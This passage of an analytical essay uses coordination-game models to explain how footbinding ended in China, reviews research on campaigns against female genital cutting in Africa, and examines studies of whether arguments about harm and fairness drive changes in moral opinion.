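A pledge can let families stop footbinding. Suppose that 50 of the county's 1,000 families promise not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. If they still matched at random across the county, natural feet would give them a payoff of only 0.25. If they marry among themselves, they get 5, while a family that breaks the promise must look outside the group and gets 3. A small group offers fewer suitable husbands, but even if that lowers each family's payoff by 1, keeping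 the pledge is still better than binding. Members also have a reason to recruit, since each new family gives them more matches to choose from.

Arguments against binding work in a less visible way. Suppose a campaign convinces people that bound feet are worth 1 less than they had thought, so the bottom row of the table becomes 3 and 2. The share of families needed to tip the county then falls from three quarters to a half. If everyone is still binding, nobody changes what they do, and the campaign looks like a failure even though it has brought the end of binding closer. Mackie therefore advises reformers to measure early progress by attitudes rather than behaviour.

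### Accidents and neighbours

A county could perhaps also escape by luck, if enough families happened to stop at the same time, but the economist Peyton Young showed in 1993 why chance tends to favour the worse norm. In his model, people respond sensibly to what they have seen others do, but occasionally make mistakes. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) summarises his result for games like this one: if mistakes are rare, in the long run the population spends almost all its time at the norm that is safer for someone who has no idea what others will do. Here that norm is footbinding, because against a family that is equally likely to accept or refuse natural feet, bound feet are worth 3.5 on average and natural feet 2.5.

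The reason is that it takes far fewer deviations to move a county off the better norm than off the worse one. Suppose a family watches 20 others, each of which has a one in ten chance of deviating from its usual practice this year. If all 20 normally bind, at least 16 must deviate before the family prefers natural feet, and the chance of that is about one in three trillion. If all 20 normally leave feet natural, six deviations are enough to make the family prefer binding, and the chance of that is about one in 90.

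The result has limits. *Coalitional stochastic stability* notes that such switches can take an extremely long time, and on these figures a county that had to wait for 16 simultaneous mistakes would wait far longer than China has existed. In a small group, one person may be able to shorten the wait. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) points out that a religious leader or village elder can sometimes move a village to a new norm by setting a public example. But prominent people have the most to lose if the attempt fails, so they may be among the least willing to try.

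Boyd and Richerson reached a more hopeful conclusion by modelling learning differently. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), they show that a norm that benefits a group can spread quickly if people sometimes imitate successful members of other groups. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, explains that such a norm can start in a single group and spread to others that were stuck with a worse one.

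The county game can show how this works, although the following is a simplified version and not their model. Suppose everyone in the next village has natural feet and gets 5. Families in the binding village compare themselves with others and copy those who do better, more readily the bigger the difference. A share m of these comparisons are with the next village and the rest are local. The share of families with natural feet then changes in proportion to

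(1 − q)[m(2 − q) − (1 − m)q(3 − 4q)]

The first term in the square brackets measures how strongly the next village's example encourages families to stop footbinding. The second measures how strongly they are discouraged at home, where the first families to stop are doing badly. If a tenth of comparisons are with the next village, natural feet stall at about 8 per cent, but if more than about 26 per cent are, natural feet take over. The next village does not return to footbinding, because its families see only people who are worse off than they are. Ille (2011), in *The Dynamics of Norms and Convention under Local Interactions and Imitation*, likewise finds that the better but riskier norm can win when people copy the most successful person they know instead of working out their own best reply.

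But people have to notice that their neighbours are better off and connect this with the norm. Chinese families had neighbours with natural feet for centuries. Hakka women did not bind their feet, and neither did Manchu women, whose people ruled China from 1644. Many Chinese saw natural feet as a sign of foreignness or poverty rather than as something better that they might adopt.

### How footbinding ended

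According to Mackie, footbinding began in or near the imperial palace around the tenth or eleventh century, when an emperor with thousands of women wanted to keep them from other men. Families who hoped to place a daughter at court copied the practice, and families below them copied it in turn. Mackie compares this to the front row of a theatre standing up. Everyone behind has to stand too, nobody sees any better, and people stay on their feet after the front row has gone home. By 1835 footbinding affected 50 to 80 per cent of women, depending on the place.

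The Manchus tried to ban footbinding in 1665, with intimidating penalties, and failed. Influential Chinese writers condemned it throughout the nineteenth century without visible effect. In 1874 missionaries founded the first society against footbinding, for their converts. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, a method borrowed from American campaigners who pledged to give up alcohol. Western women started a national society for non-Christians in 1895. Chinese reformers set up their own in Shanghai two years later, and it eventually had 300,000 members.

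These societies taught people about the harm footbinding did, told them that the rest of the world did not bind feet, and organised pledges against the practice. They also appealed to shame over China's recent humiliations. The reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor in 1898 that footbinding made foreigners laugh at the country. By 1908 Chinese women were leading the society that Western women had founded, and in 1912 the new republic banned footbinding.

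Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area about 125 miles south of Beijing, 99 per cent of women born by 1889 had bound feet. The figure was 94 per cent for those born around 1899 and zero for those born in 1919. Since girls' feet were first bound at about six to eight, the practice must have collapsed there between roughly 1905 and 1925, after lasting for most of a millennium.

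The speed with which footbinding ended fits the coordination game well. Mackie also argues that general modernisation cannot explain it, because other changes in family life came later and more slowly. In Chinese cities, parents still arranged more than half of marriages between 1900 and 1938. In the 1860s, greater prosperity seemed to be spreading footbinding, since more families could do without their daughters' work in the fields.

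The decline of footbinding in Taiwan is harder to credit to voluntary pledges. *What led to the demise of foot binding* reports that the share of adult women there with bound feet fell from 68 per cent in 1905 to 11 per cent in 1920. Most of these women were too old to have escaped binding as girls, so many must have taken off their bandages, which was painful and left some of them barely able to walk. Taiwan's Japanese colonial government banned footbinding in 1915, and the ban succeeded even though an earlier one by foreign rulers, in 1665, had failed.

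The game may explain the difference. A ban can work like a pledge if each family expects the others to obey it. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on one morning in 1967, which drivers could not have done by each deciding separately. In 1665 hardly anyone had reason to think the neighbours would stop binding, but by 1915 Taiwanese reformers had already campaigned against it and the colonial police could reach every village.

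### Cotton and railways

Bossen and Gates think Mackie misunderstood what footbinding was for. On their account, mothers bound girls' feet to keep them sitting at work that earned money, such as spinning cotton, and the custom died out when factories made this handwork worthless. The anthropologist Melissa Brown says in a report by Harvard University (2018) that girls who made goods for sale or exchange were more likely to have bound feet. In some counties they spun more cotton than enslaved women and girls on Thomas Jefferson's plantations, who used similar technology. Brown thinks binding ended in the countryside because a new road or railway brought in cheap goods, not because of social pressure.

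Two facts about rural women support this account. The women Gates surveyed almost never remembered any propaganda against footbinding. Among 7,314 women who grew up in the countryside before 1949, there was no significant difference in most regions between those with and without bound feet in their chances of marrying into a wealthier household.

The second fact is less damaging to Mackie than the first. His argument requires only that families thought a girl would have trouble marrying without bound feet, whether or not binding won her a rich husband, and many women said that nobody would want a daughter-in-law with big feet. But if reformers never reached most villages, their arguments and pledges can hardly have ended footbinding there. Mackie replies that village families may have copied urban elites whom the reformers had persuaded, and that the two explanations complement each other.

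He is right that they fit together. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (Fan and Wu, 2023) combines them in one theory and finds support for both parts in archival data. When Chinese men gained more chances to rise in society, families competed harder to marry their daughters to successful men, and footbinding spread. It was less common where families lost more labour to it. In the county game, part of the value of bound feet could be the thread a girl spins while she sits still. If factory thread makes her spinning worthless and lowers the bottom row of the table by 1, the tipping point falls to a half, as it did after the successful campaign.

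The cause of the collapse therefore can't be inferred from its speed. In Tinghsien both explanations fit, because the railway from Beijing to Hankou reached the area in the same decades that reformers were active. The permanence of the change is better evidence. Footbinding never came back, even when other old customs later revived. If only expectations had changed and binding were still the safer choice, some places would probably have relapsed. It seems more likely that binding itself had become less valuable to families, either because they had learned the harm it did or because the handwork was gone.

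So arguments against footbinding probably persuaded many urban families, who heard them and gave up the practice before the economics of marriage changed. For rural families, who were the large majority, the evidence points more to cheap cloth and imitation as the reasons they stopped.

### Genital cutting and the villages of Senegal

Mackie wrote about footbinding because he wanted to end female genital cutting. The term covers several practices, from pricking to the removal of the clitoris and labia. In infibulation, the most severe, the cutter also closes the wound so that it heals with only a small opening. The name is disputed. Campaigners usually say "mutilation", many people who practise it say "circumcision", and *National politics as international process* uses "cutting" as a middle ground. Cutting has no known health benefit and can cause bleeding, infection, infertility and dangerous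 childbirth.

Mackie thought infibulation was the same kind of trap as footbinding. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 60 per cent of the women wanted to abolish cutting, but 66 per cent planned to have it done to their daughters. He added that people find it hard to learn what they are missing. An interviewer asked Sudanese women whether urinating was normal for them and, having nothing to compare it with, they said yes. When she asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes.

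Mackie predicted that pledges would work in Africa as they had in China, and villagers in Senegal tried them without having heard of his theory. Tostan, an organisation that the American educator Molly Melching founded in 1991, ran long courses there in local languages on health, literacy and human rights. In 1997 women who had taken the course in the village of Malicounda Bambara announced that their village would stop cutting. Neighbouring communities were angry. Demba Diawara, an imam from another village, agreed with the women's aim but told Melching that one village could not decide alone, because its families married into others. He walked from village to village talking to his relatives, and in 1998 thirteen villages made a joint declaration. Mackie later wrote that these villages had devised their own pledges after deliberation.

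This looks much like selection by reasons. The villagers discussed the practice for months, in their own language, with people they trusted, and the pledge let them act on their conclusion. How often it worked is less certain. Nafissatou Diop and Ian Askew compared villages in the programme with similar villages outside it. They reported in 2009 that approval of cutting fell and that women said they had cut fewer of their young daughters. The improvement extended to women who had not attended the classes, as one would expect if neighbours influence one another. But Senegal had made cutting a crime in 1999, so mothers had a good reason to under-report it, especially after a course that condemned it. In 2012, Rigmor Berg and Eva Denison reviewed eight controlled studies of efforts to end cutting and rated all of them methodologically weak.

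Cutting has not declined across Senegal as footbinding did in Tinghsien. In national surveys, the share of women aged 15 to 49 who said they had been cut fell only from about 28 per cent in 2005 to about 25 per cent in 2019. These figures lag because they include women whose parents made the decision decades earlier. Still, thousands of communities had joined public declarations against cutting by 2019, and Mackie had predicted that if the practice ended, it would end quickly.

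### Sudanese villages that never agreed

A convention should leave a visible pattern. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, looked for it in Sudan. They began with a version of Mackie's game in which a successful marriage is worth b to a family, cutting a daughter costs c, and two families can arrange a marriage only if both cut or neither does. If a share p of families cut, then cutting brings pb − c and not cutting brings (1 − p)b. The two are equal when

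p = (b + c)/2b

With b = 10 and c = 2, the threshold is 60 per cent. If the theory is right, communities that start above it should end up with cutting rates close to 100 per cent, and those that start below it with rates close to zero.

People may lie to strangers about cutting, so Efferson and colleagues measured it less directly. Families in the state of Gezira put henna on a young girl's feet only when they have her cut. In the summer of 2013, photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls entering primary school in 45 communities, and doctors asked each girl during a routine examination whether she had been "purified".

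In one of the 45 communities, every girl had undergone cutting. In the other 44, some girls had been cut and others had not, and the rates spread smoothly from low to high. A statistical model that gave each community its own rate fitted the data far better than one that divided communities into two types. Tests of more than 2,000 adults' attitudes also did not show two distinct groups.

A defender of the convention theory could explain the mixed villages in at least two ways, but both have problems. The villages might contain separate circles of families who marry only among themselves, but Efferson and colleagues extended the model to allow this and found that such a mixture would not be stable. Or the villages might all have been in the middle of a change, since older surveys found cutting almost universal in northern Sudan. But a tipping process should be over quickly, so catching 44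 villages halfway through at once would be odd.

A better reply is that families differ in how many others must stop cutting before they will. The economist interviewed in Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point* found something like this in data on five generations of women. Suppose 20% of families would stop whatever their neighbours did, 30% would stop once 20% had, and the remaining 50% would stop only once 70% had. The first two groups would stop and the third would continue, so cutting would stay at 50% even though 80% of families base their decision on what their neighbours do.

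The Sudanese data therefore refute the idea that a whole village shares one tipping point, but not the idea that families influence one another. Efferson and colleagues say that marriage prospects matter to some families in every community they studied. Without a shared tipping point, a public declaration may gather only the families who were already inclined to stop and have little effect on the rest, as Vogt explains in an article from the University of Zurich. In the example above, a pledge that recruited the first half of the village would change nothing further, but one that also won over another fifth would end the practice. Efferson told Dewedar that the study had not tested any intervention, so it does not show that Tostan's approach fails.

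### Four films

If families in the same village disagree, reformers may not need to bring in new values from outside. Vogt, Zaid and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Cultural Attitudes on Female Genital Cutting*, made four versions of a 90-minute film about an extended family in rural Sudan. All four had the same main plot of love and deception. Three also included about 27 minutes of the family arguing over whether to cut the daughters. The argument was about health, purity and religion in one version, the girls' marriage prospects in another, and both in the third. The fourth version did not mention cutting.

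Vogt and colleagues measured attitudes with a computer test of how readily people associated cut and uncut girls with good or bad words. Immediately after watching, 36 per cent of those who saw the film without the argument had positive associations with uncut girls, compared with 67 to 73 per cent of those who saw one of the three other versions.

Most of this soon wore off. In a second experiment, in 122 communities, Vogt and colleagues tested people about a week after the film. Only the version with both kinds of argument still had a clear effect, of about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with more than half a standard deviation in the first experiment. Most of the remaining effect came from people who had been less hostile to uncut girls to begin with. Nobody measured whether families later cut fewer daughters.

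All three films about cutting end with the family asking an elderly grandfather, who approves of stopping and compares cutting with facial scarring, an old Sudanese custom that has nearly disappeared. Viewers who changed their minds, at least briefly, may therefore have been following him as much as the arguments. The experiment cannot separate the two influences, because no version had the grandfather refuse after the family argued.

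### Who is imposing on whom?

Opponents of the global campaign against cutting call it moral imperialism, and they can cite many episodes from its history. When missionaries and British officials tried to stop the practice among the Kikuyu of Kenya, Jomo Kenyatta, later the country's first president, argued that it held his people together. In Meru, also in Kenya, a council of local men banned cutting in 1956 with British support, and girls responded by cutting one another with razor blades. At a United Nations women's conference in Copenhagen in 1980, some African delegates who opposed cutting on health grounds felt obliged to defend it against Western feminists who called it savage.

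The charge became more detailed in September 2025, when the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published "Harms of the current global anti-FGM campaign" by a group of scholars including Fuambai Ahmadu, an anthropologist of Sierra Leonean descent who chose to undergo the procedure as an adult. They argue that campaigners exaggerate typical harms, expose migrant families to suspicion and their daughters to intrusive examinations, and apply a double standard, since the same Western countries allow parents to circumcise boys and adult women to buy cosmetic genital surgery.

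Some of this is persuasive. The double standard is real, though a critic of female cutting could remove it by protecting boys as well. Mackie, who supports the campaign, agrees that treating loving parents as bad people will provoke resistance. But "imperialism" implies a community on one side and foreigners on the other, whereas in Sudan, Vogt and colleagues point out, people disagree about cutting within the same village and even the same household. As with the Mormons, outsiders who stay silent may simply leave the decision to whoever has the most power in each family.

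Many of the campaigners also come from communities that practise cutting. *The Saleema initiative in Sudan to abandon female genital mutilation* (Evans, Donahue and colleagues, 2020) describes an effort to build positive associations with girls who remain uncut. The campaign uses the Arabic word *saleema*, meaning whole or unharmed, because the usual local word for an uncut girl is an insult. In Gambia, Jaha Dukureh, who underwent infibulation as a baby, helped win a ban in 2015. Such campaigners reply that the critics treat African women as if they could only be the targets of campaigns and could not lead their own. Many do take foreign money, however, and donors' preferences can influence which local voices people abroad hear. *National politics as international process* notes that international activists have treated a national law against cutting as an invitation to work in the country.

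Both opponents and supporters of bans on cutting have gone to court. In Gambia, the first convictions under the ban led to a bill to repeal it. The bill's supporters said the ban violated their religion and culture. Parliament rejected the bill in July 2024. Opponents of the ban then went to the Supreme Court, which was hearing their case in early 2026. In Sierra Leone, where cutting is part of women's initiation into the Bondo society, no law expressly prohibited it. In 2016, members of the society seized Kadijatu Balaima Allieu and cut her against her will. She took the government to the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. In July 2025 the court ruled in her favour and told Sierra Leone to make the practice a crime.

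Allieu's case meets Mill's condition for interfering with the Mormons, since a person who had suffered from the practice asked outsiders for help. Most girls cannot do that. A six-year-old in Gezira does not know that she could ask for help, and she will never be able to undo the cutting. This gives outsiders a good reason to support laws that protect children, even where most adults would rather keep the practice. However, the Manchus' experience suggests that such laws do little until families expect one another to obey them.

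Adult women are a harder case. Tatu Kamau, a doctor, asked Kenya's High Court to let adults choose cutting for themselves. The court refused in 2021, partly because families and communities put pressure on women to be cut. The coordination game gives this reasoning some support. A woman who agrees to cutting because nobody will marry her otherwise has not shown that she would want it if others stopped demanding it. But the same argument would disqualify many other choices that people make in order to marry, and it does not apply to a woman like Ahmadu, who grew up in the United States and could have married without being cut.

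Some Sierra Leonean women are trying to keep what they value in the custom without the cutting. Rugiatu Turay, a campaigner who was initiated as a girl, has worked with the women who perform initiations to organise "bloodless rites" that keep the teaching, singing and celebration. Families who attend can see an uncut girl become a full member of her community, and others can judge from her later life whether she has lost anything.

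## Moral opinion since the 1970s: do better arguments win?

Nobody polled Chinese families while footbinding was dying out, so historians have to infer what changed their minds. Later changes are better documented because the General Social Survey has asked American adults many of the same moral questions since 1972. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) reports that more than 40 per cent of them supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question.

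American opinion on most moral issues has become more liberal since the 1970s, among conservatives as well as liberals. In 2019, Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson proposed an explanation in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They studied 74 issues over 44 years and concluded that opinions spread when people can defend them with arguments about harm and fairness. If they are right, Americans have been selecting norms through argument, without anyone controlling the result.

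### Scoring the arguments

The explanation starts from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral arguments into a few kinds. In surveys, both liberals and conservatives say that harm, fairness and liberty matter to their moral judgments. Conservatives give similar weight to loyalty, authority and purity, which liberals tend to consider much less relevant. An opinion has an argument advantage if people can defend it more easily than its opposite with the kinds of argument that everyone accepts.

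Respondents, rather than the researchers, judge the arguments. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) describes the procedure. Respondents answer a moral question yes or no, then tick the arguments on a list that support their answer. They also tick the arguments they would expect from someone who gave the opposite answer. Only arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty count towards the score.

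Suppose a survey asks whether same-sex couples should be allowed to marry, and one respondent ticks fairness and liberty for "yes" and authority and purity for "no". "Yes" has two of the four kinds of argument that count and "no" has none, so the score for "yes" is 2/4 − 0/4 = 0.5. A second respondent ticks fairness for "yes" and harm for "no", perhaps thinking of children, which gives 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The average is 0.25, which would be a large advantage, since the scores Eriksson and colleagues calculated for 27 issues in another American survey ran from −0.24 to 0.28.

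A high score predicts that "yes" will gain support quickly. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* contrasts same-sex marriage with euthanasia and pornography, where opinion moves more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments. Jansson and Strimling (2025) report in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* that the scores explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed on the 74 issues. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity explained little. The opinions with the advantage started out more popular among liberals than conservatives, and they gained support in both groups.

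Eriksson and colleagues found that scores based on liberals' answers were almost the same as scores based on conservatives' answers (correlation 0.92), which suggests that respondents were not simply crediting their own side with the good arguments. A conservative who opposes same-sex marriage, for example, can still see that its supporters are appealing to fairness.

A bigger problem is that the researchers collected the scores recently, while the trends began in the 1970s. In 1972 American psychiatrists still classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, and many people would have ticked "harm" against it. If Americans came to see gay rights as a matter of fairness because the campaign was succeeding, the score is partly a result of the trend it is supposed to explain. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge in *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025) that nobody has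 directly tested whether the scores stay the same over time.

### How the trend would work

The theory comes with a mathematical model. Let *l* be the share of liberals who hold the opinion with the advantage, *c* the share of conservatives who do, and *p* the share of the whole population. A proportion *q* of the population is liberal. In each period people occasionally hear an argument for somebody else's opinion and switch. Conservatives switch equally readily in both directions. Liberals switch to the advantaged opinion just as readily, but they are less likely to leave it, by a fraction *a*, which stands for the size of the advantage. If *k* combines how often people hear arguments and how often they give way to them, then

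change in *c* = *k*[(1 − *c*)*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)] = *kq*(*l* − *c*)

change in *l* = *k*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]

Averaging the two groups by size makes most of the terms cancel:

change in *p* = *kqa* × *l*(1 − *p*)

The last factor, *l*(1 − *p*), is how often a liberal who holds the advantaged opinion hears from someone who rejects it. So the whole trend comes from liberals who hear the other side and keep their opinion when a conservative in their place might have given it up.

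Suppose half the population is liberal, half of each group holds the opinion, *k* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.4. In the first period, support for the opinion rises by one percentage point among liberals and doesn't change among conservatives. Support among conservatives then starts to rise, because more of the liberals they meet now hold the opinion. Opinion would not change if everyone were conservative. If everyone were liberal, the formula would become *p*(1 − *p*)*ka*, which is the opening section's model with *r* = *ka* and *s* = 0.

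This gives reason a smaller role in the theory than it first appears to have. Each conservative who switches has heard an argument and accepted it, but would have accepted an argument for the other side just as readily. Conservatives end up with the advantaged opinion because they hear it defended more often.

Jansson and Strimling tested the assumption that liberals and conservatives respond to different kinds of argument. They asked 375 Americans how far they agreed with nine positions, on a scale from −100 to 100, and asked again a week later. Before answering again, some read arguments about harm and fairness, some read arguments about loyalty, authority or purity, and the rest read none. Compared with those who read none, both liberals and conservatives who read about harm and fairness moved about nine points towards the positions. The other arguments moved conservatives by eight points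 and had no clear effect on liberals. These shifts are small on a 200-point scale, and they may not have lasted, since the researchers measured them straight after the reading.

Eriksson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary conversation. Liberals who often discussed politics held more liberal moral opinions than liberals who rarely did, especially on issues where the argument advantage was large. Among conservatives, how often they discussed politics made little difference. The model predicts both findings, but the first also has a simpler explanation. Liberals who often discuss politics may just know better what other liberals think.

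### Forecasts and foreign countries

Explaining old trends is easier than predicting new ones. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) therefore published forecasts for 102 issues in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* before the next General Social Survey came out. The survey asked about 60 of them. The forecasts got the direction of change right for 68 per cent of these, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but explained only 13 per cent of the variation in how much opinion changed.

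The period was difficult to forecast. The pandemic forced the survey online, and its response rate dropped from 60 to 17 per cent. The police murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol also changed opinions about race, policing and free speech. When the researchers removed 14 questions connected with those events, the forecasts got the direction of change right for 76 per cent of the remaining questions and explained 39 per cent of the variation. But the researchers decided to do this after seeing the results. In the comparison they had planned, the argument scores did no better than extending each issue's past trend. A three-year comparison is a weak test, though, because they had expected the scores to do better only over longer periods.

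In 2025, Strimling and colleagues tested the theory abroad, using 33 questions from international surveys in 94 societies. Americans and Greeks rated the arguments on a finer scale than before, and their scores were nearly identical. Across the 33 questions, argument advantage correlated at 0.63 with the direction and speed of change. In the table below, the odds are the share of people who agree divided by the share who do not. If the odds are multiplied by 1.9 over ten years, for example, agreement that starts at 20 per cent rises to 32 per cent.

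| Opinion | Argument advantage | Odds multiply per decade by |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 1.90 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 1.43 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 0.68 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | 1.15 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | 0.79 |

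The first four rows fit the theory, but the last three do not. Strimling and colleagues suggest that support for immigrants' rights fell because immigration had grown, and people's worries about its consequences had grown with it. That is plausible, but it means circumstances can outweigh a large argument advantage for decades. They offer no comparable explanation for the growing acceptance of beating children, for which they had data from only 35 countries.

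The theory also assumes that people are free to argue. Strimling is quoted in Nautilus as saying that effective arguments are not enough and that people have to be discussing the question. The main planned analysis in the 2025 study therefore excluded societies that strongly restrict speech, though the correlation of 0.63 includes them.

### How often adults change their minds

In the model, individual adults change their minds, but Kiley and Vaisey doubt that many do. Most surveys have different respondents each time, so support for a view could rise because people changed their minds or because older people died and younger ones with different opinions reached adulthood. Between 2006 and 2014, however, some respondents to the General Social Survey gave three interviews over four years. Kiley and Vaisey used these interviews to examine 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour.

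They had to separate lasting changes from noise, since people misread questions or answer differently on a bad day. Suppose a woman rates a policy 4 out of 10 in her first interview and 8 in her second. If she has really changed her mind, the best guess for her third answer is 8. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, the best guess is the average, 6. Kiley and Vaisey's equation allows for both:

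predicted third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

If φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally informative, which suggests settled views. The closer φ is to 1, the more people have updated. β measures how consistent people are and would be zero if they answered at random. The constant α absorbs any shift shared by everyone.

For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all the changes were noise, about half of these people, 129, should have kept their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the difference, 18 people, as evidence of lasting change. That is probably too low, because some people who had really changed their minds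 would be among the 129. If everyone who had really changed kept the new answer, and half of the others did so by chance, then 37 people really changed their minds, which is still under 2 per cent of the sample.

About 40 per cent of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. Lasting change was sometimes concentrated among people under 30. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that most cultural change comes from new generations replacing old ones. Gay rights were the main exception among moral issues, since adults updated their views on all six questions about them. Support for legal marijuana was also rising quickly, but mostly through younger generations.

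Jansson and Strimling reply that opinion has moved too fast for generational change to explain it. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If 1 per cent of adults changed their minds for good every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move 20 points in 40 years, but only 2 per cent of adults would change during a four-year study. Kiley and Vaisey's method would also miss a shift in which everyone moved by the same amount, because α absorbs it. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six longer-running panels and argues that people remain open to change after major life events.

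Generational change could still involve reasons. A teenager who hears both sides of an argument before her opinions have settled may be freer than her grandfather to choose on the merits, but she may also be picking up her friends' opinions. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with a survey that starts at age 18. If most opinions form before then, the survey also misses the period when arguments would matter most.

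### The world is moving apart

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) found that countries' values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022, using World Values Survey data on over 400,000 people in 76 countries. One might expect the opposite if people everywhere were responding to the same arguments. Countries diverged most on values connected with tolerance and self-expression, such as whether homosexuality, divorce or abortion can be justified and how important it is for children to be obedient. People in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became steadily more permissive, while opinion elsewhere was more stable.

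This is a problem for Huemer's argument from convergence, but less of one for Strimling's theory. Suppose 30 per cent of people accept homosexuality in one country and 20 per cent in another. If the odds of acceptance multiply by 1.9 a decade in the first and by 1.2 in the second, after 30 years the figures are about 75 and 30 per cent. The gap has grown from 10 points to 45, although both countries have become more accepting. If both trends continued for long enough, the gap would close again. Strimling and colleagues found that opinion moved faster where people rely more on arguments about harm and fairness.

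Different speeds cannot explain everything, however. Between 2000 and 2020, teaching children to work hard became less important to people in Canada and more important to people in Hong Kong, even though incomes grew by similar amounts in both places. Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries had become more alike. They may be imitating each other, or people who share languages and media may be hearing the same arguments. Either way, the opinions that spread in a country seem to depend a good deal on its neighbours.

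### Four days in Dallas

Survey opinions come from a mixture of argument, habit and loyalty, and a deliberation experiment tries to give argument more influence. In September 2019, "America in One Room" brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for four days. Political Science Now's *Partisan polarization is alive and well but is it insurmountable* reports that participants received balanced information, heard from experts and discussed more than 40 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated each proposal from 0 to 10. A control group answered the same questions without attending, so the organisers could separate the effect of the discussions from that of the month's news.

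The participants' views became less extreme. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues present this as a possible remedy for the hostility between the parties. But a year later, most participants had returned to their earlier policy views and feelings about the other party, according to PolicyEd, which gives the organisers' account. Their interest in politics did last. They were more likely than the control group to vote, and people who had known little about politics were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress.

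So people changed their opinions when they had good conditions for argument, but mostly changed them back once they returned to ordinary life. The effect of the Sudanese films about genital cutting also faded. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes were more likely to last when something outside the person supported them. For example, somebody who starts going to church makes friends there who expect her the following Sunday. The Senegalese villagers who gave up cutting had this kind of support because their neighbours had made the same pledge, but the voters from Dallas went home to the same families and the same news as before.

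Their opinions in Dallas were not necessarily the wiser ones. They might have been going along with the group there, then reconsidered at home.

### When opinion turns back

According to Gallup, Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 per cent in 2021 to 41 per cent in 2025, while support among Democrats rose. The fall is a useful test of Strimling's theory because same-sex marriage is the issue the theory explains best.

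This fall could not have happened in the model. Conservatives in the model move towards the advantaged opinion whenever liberals are ahead of them, and if they stopped talking to liberals altogether, their opinions would stay where they were. Part of the fall may come from changes in who calls themselves a Republican, since Gallup does not survey the same people each time. Support among all adults barely changed, from 70 to 68 per cent. But if some Republicans did change their minds, something other than the balance of arguments must have moved them.

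An obvious possible explanation is that people follow party leaders. Kiley and Vaisey point out that Barack Obama, other leading Democrats and some leading Republicans came out for same-sex marriage while adults were changing their views on it. If support rose partly because people were following their leaders, it could fall for the same reason. The arguments about fairness were much the same in 2025 as in 2021.

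### Do people just keep what suits them?

In a 2026 paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the anthropologist Manvir Singh sets out a more general theory of why some cultural practices spread, which he calls subjective selection. People keep the practices they think serve their goals, whether or not those practices work, and drop the rest. Because people everywhere have similar goals, such as getting a baby to sleep or curing an illness, unrelated societies end up with similar lullabies and healing rituals.

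Applied to morals, this would explain why arguments about harm and fairness do well, since almost everyone wants to avoid being hurt or cheated. It explains less well why people give up norms that do them no harm. A heterosexual man gains little from same-sex marriage, and the cutlers of Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose business if it ended. A commentary published alongside Singh's article makes this objection. It argues that the extension of moral concern to more people and the decline of cruel punishments go against people's narrow interests, and that any explanation must include empathy, reflection and institutions that support both.

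Singh could answer that people's ends include living up to their principles and seeing their gay children happy. That is true, but it concedes most of the point, because a theory that counts moral aims as ends is compatible with selection by reasons. Such a theory also no longer predicts which norms will win unless we already know what people care about. The commentary must still explain why empathy and reflection took so long to end practices that people had watched for centuries.

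### Good arguments or popular ones

Together, the surveys support a modest version of the claim that reasons select moral opinions. The kinds of argument available to each side help predict which way opinion will move over several decades, in many countries and among people who disagree about politics. But events, party leaders and neighbours can outweigh these arguments for years at a time, and much of the change probably happens while people are growing up, when surveys don't include them.

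The scores cannot show whether better arguments win, because they do not measure the quality of arguments. A respondent who ticks "fairness" may have a good or bad argument in mind. People also use such arguments strategically. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* reports work by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, who found that people debating women's bodily autonomy often appeal to harm to defend a position they already hold for other reasons. Listeners may still take such an argument seriously, so it can spread without having persuaded the person who made it.

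In Strimling's model, arguments about harm and fairness win because nearly everyone accepts them, while only some people accept arguments about loyalty or purity. He calls this a "built-in moral tilt" in public debate, according to the Institute for Futures Studies. If everyone in a society cared about loyalty and only half cared about harm, arguments from loyalty would win under the same equations, even if they favoured persecuting a minority. Both sides of a debate can use arguments about harm and fairness. For their experiment, Jansson and Strimling wrote one such argument for banning pornography and another against cutting the military budget.

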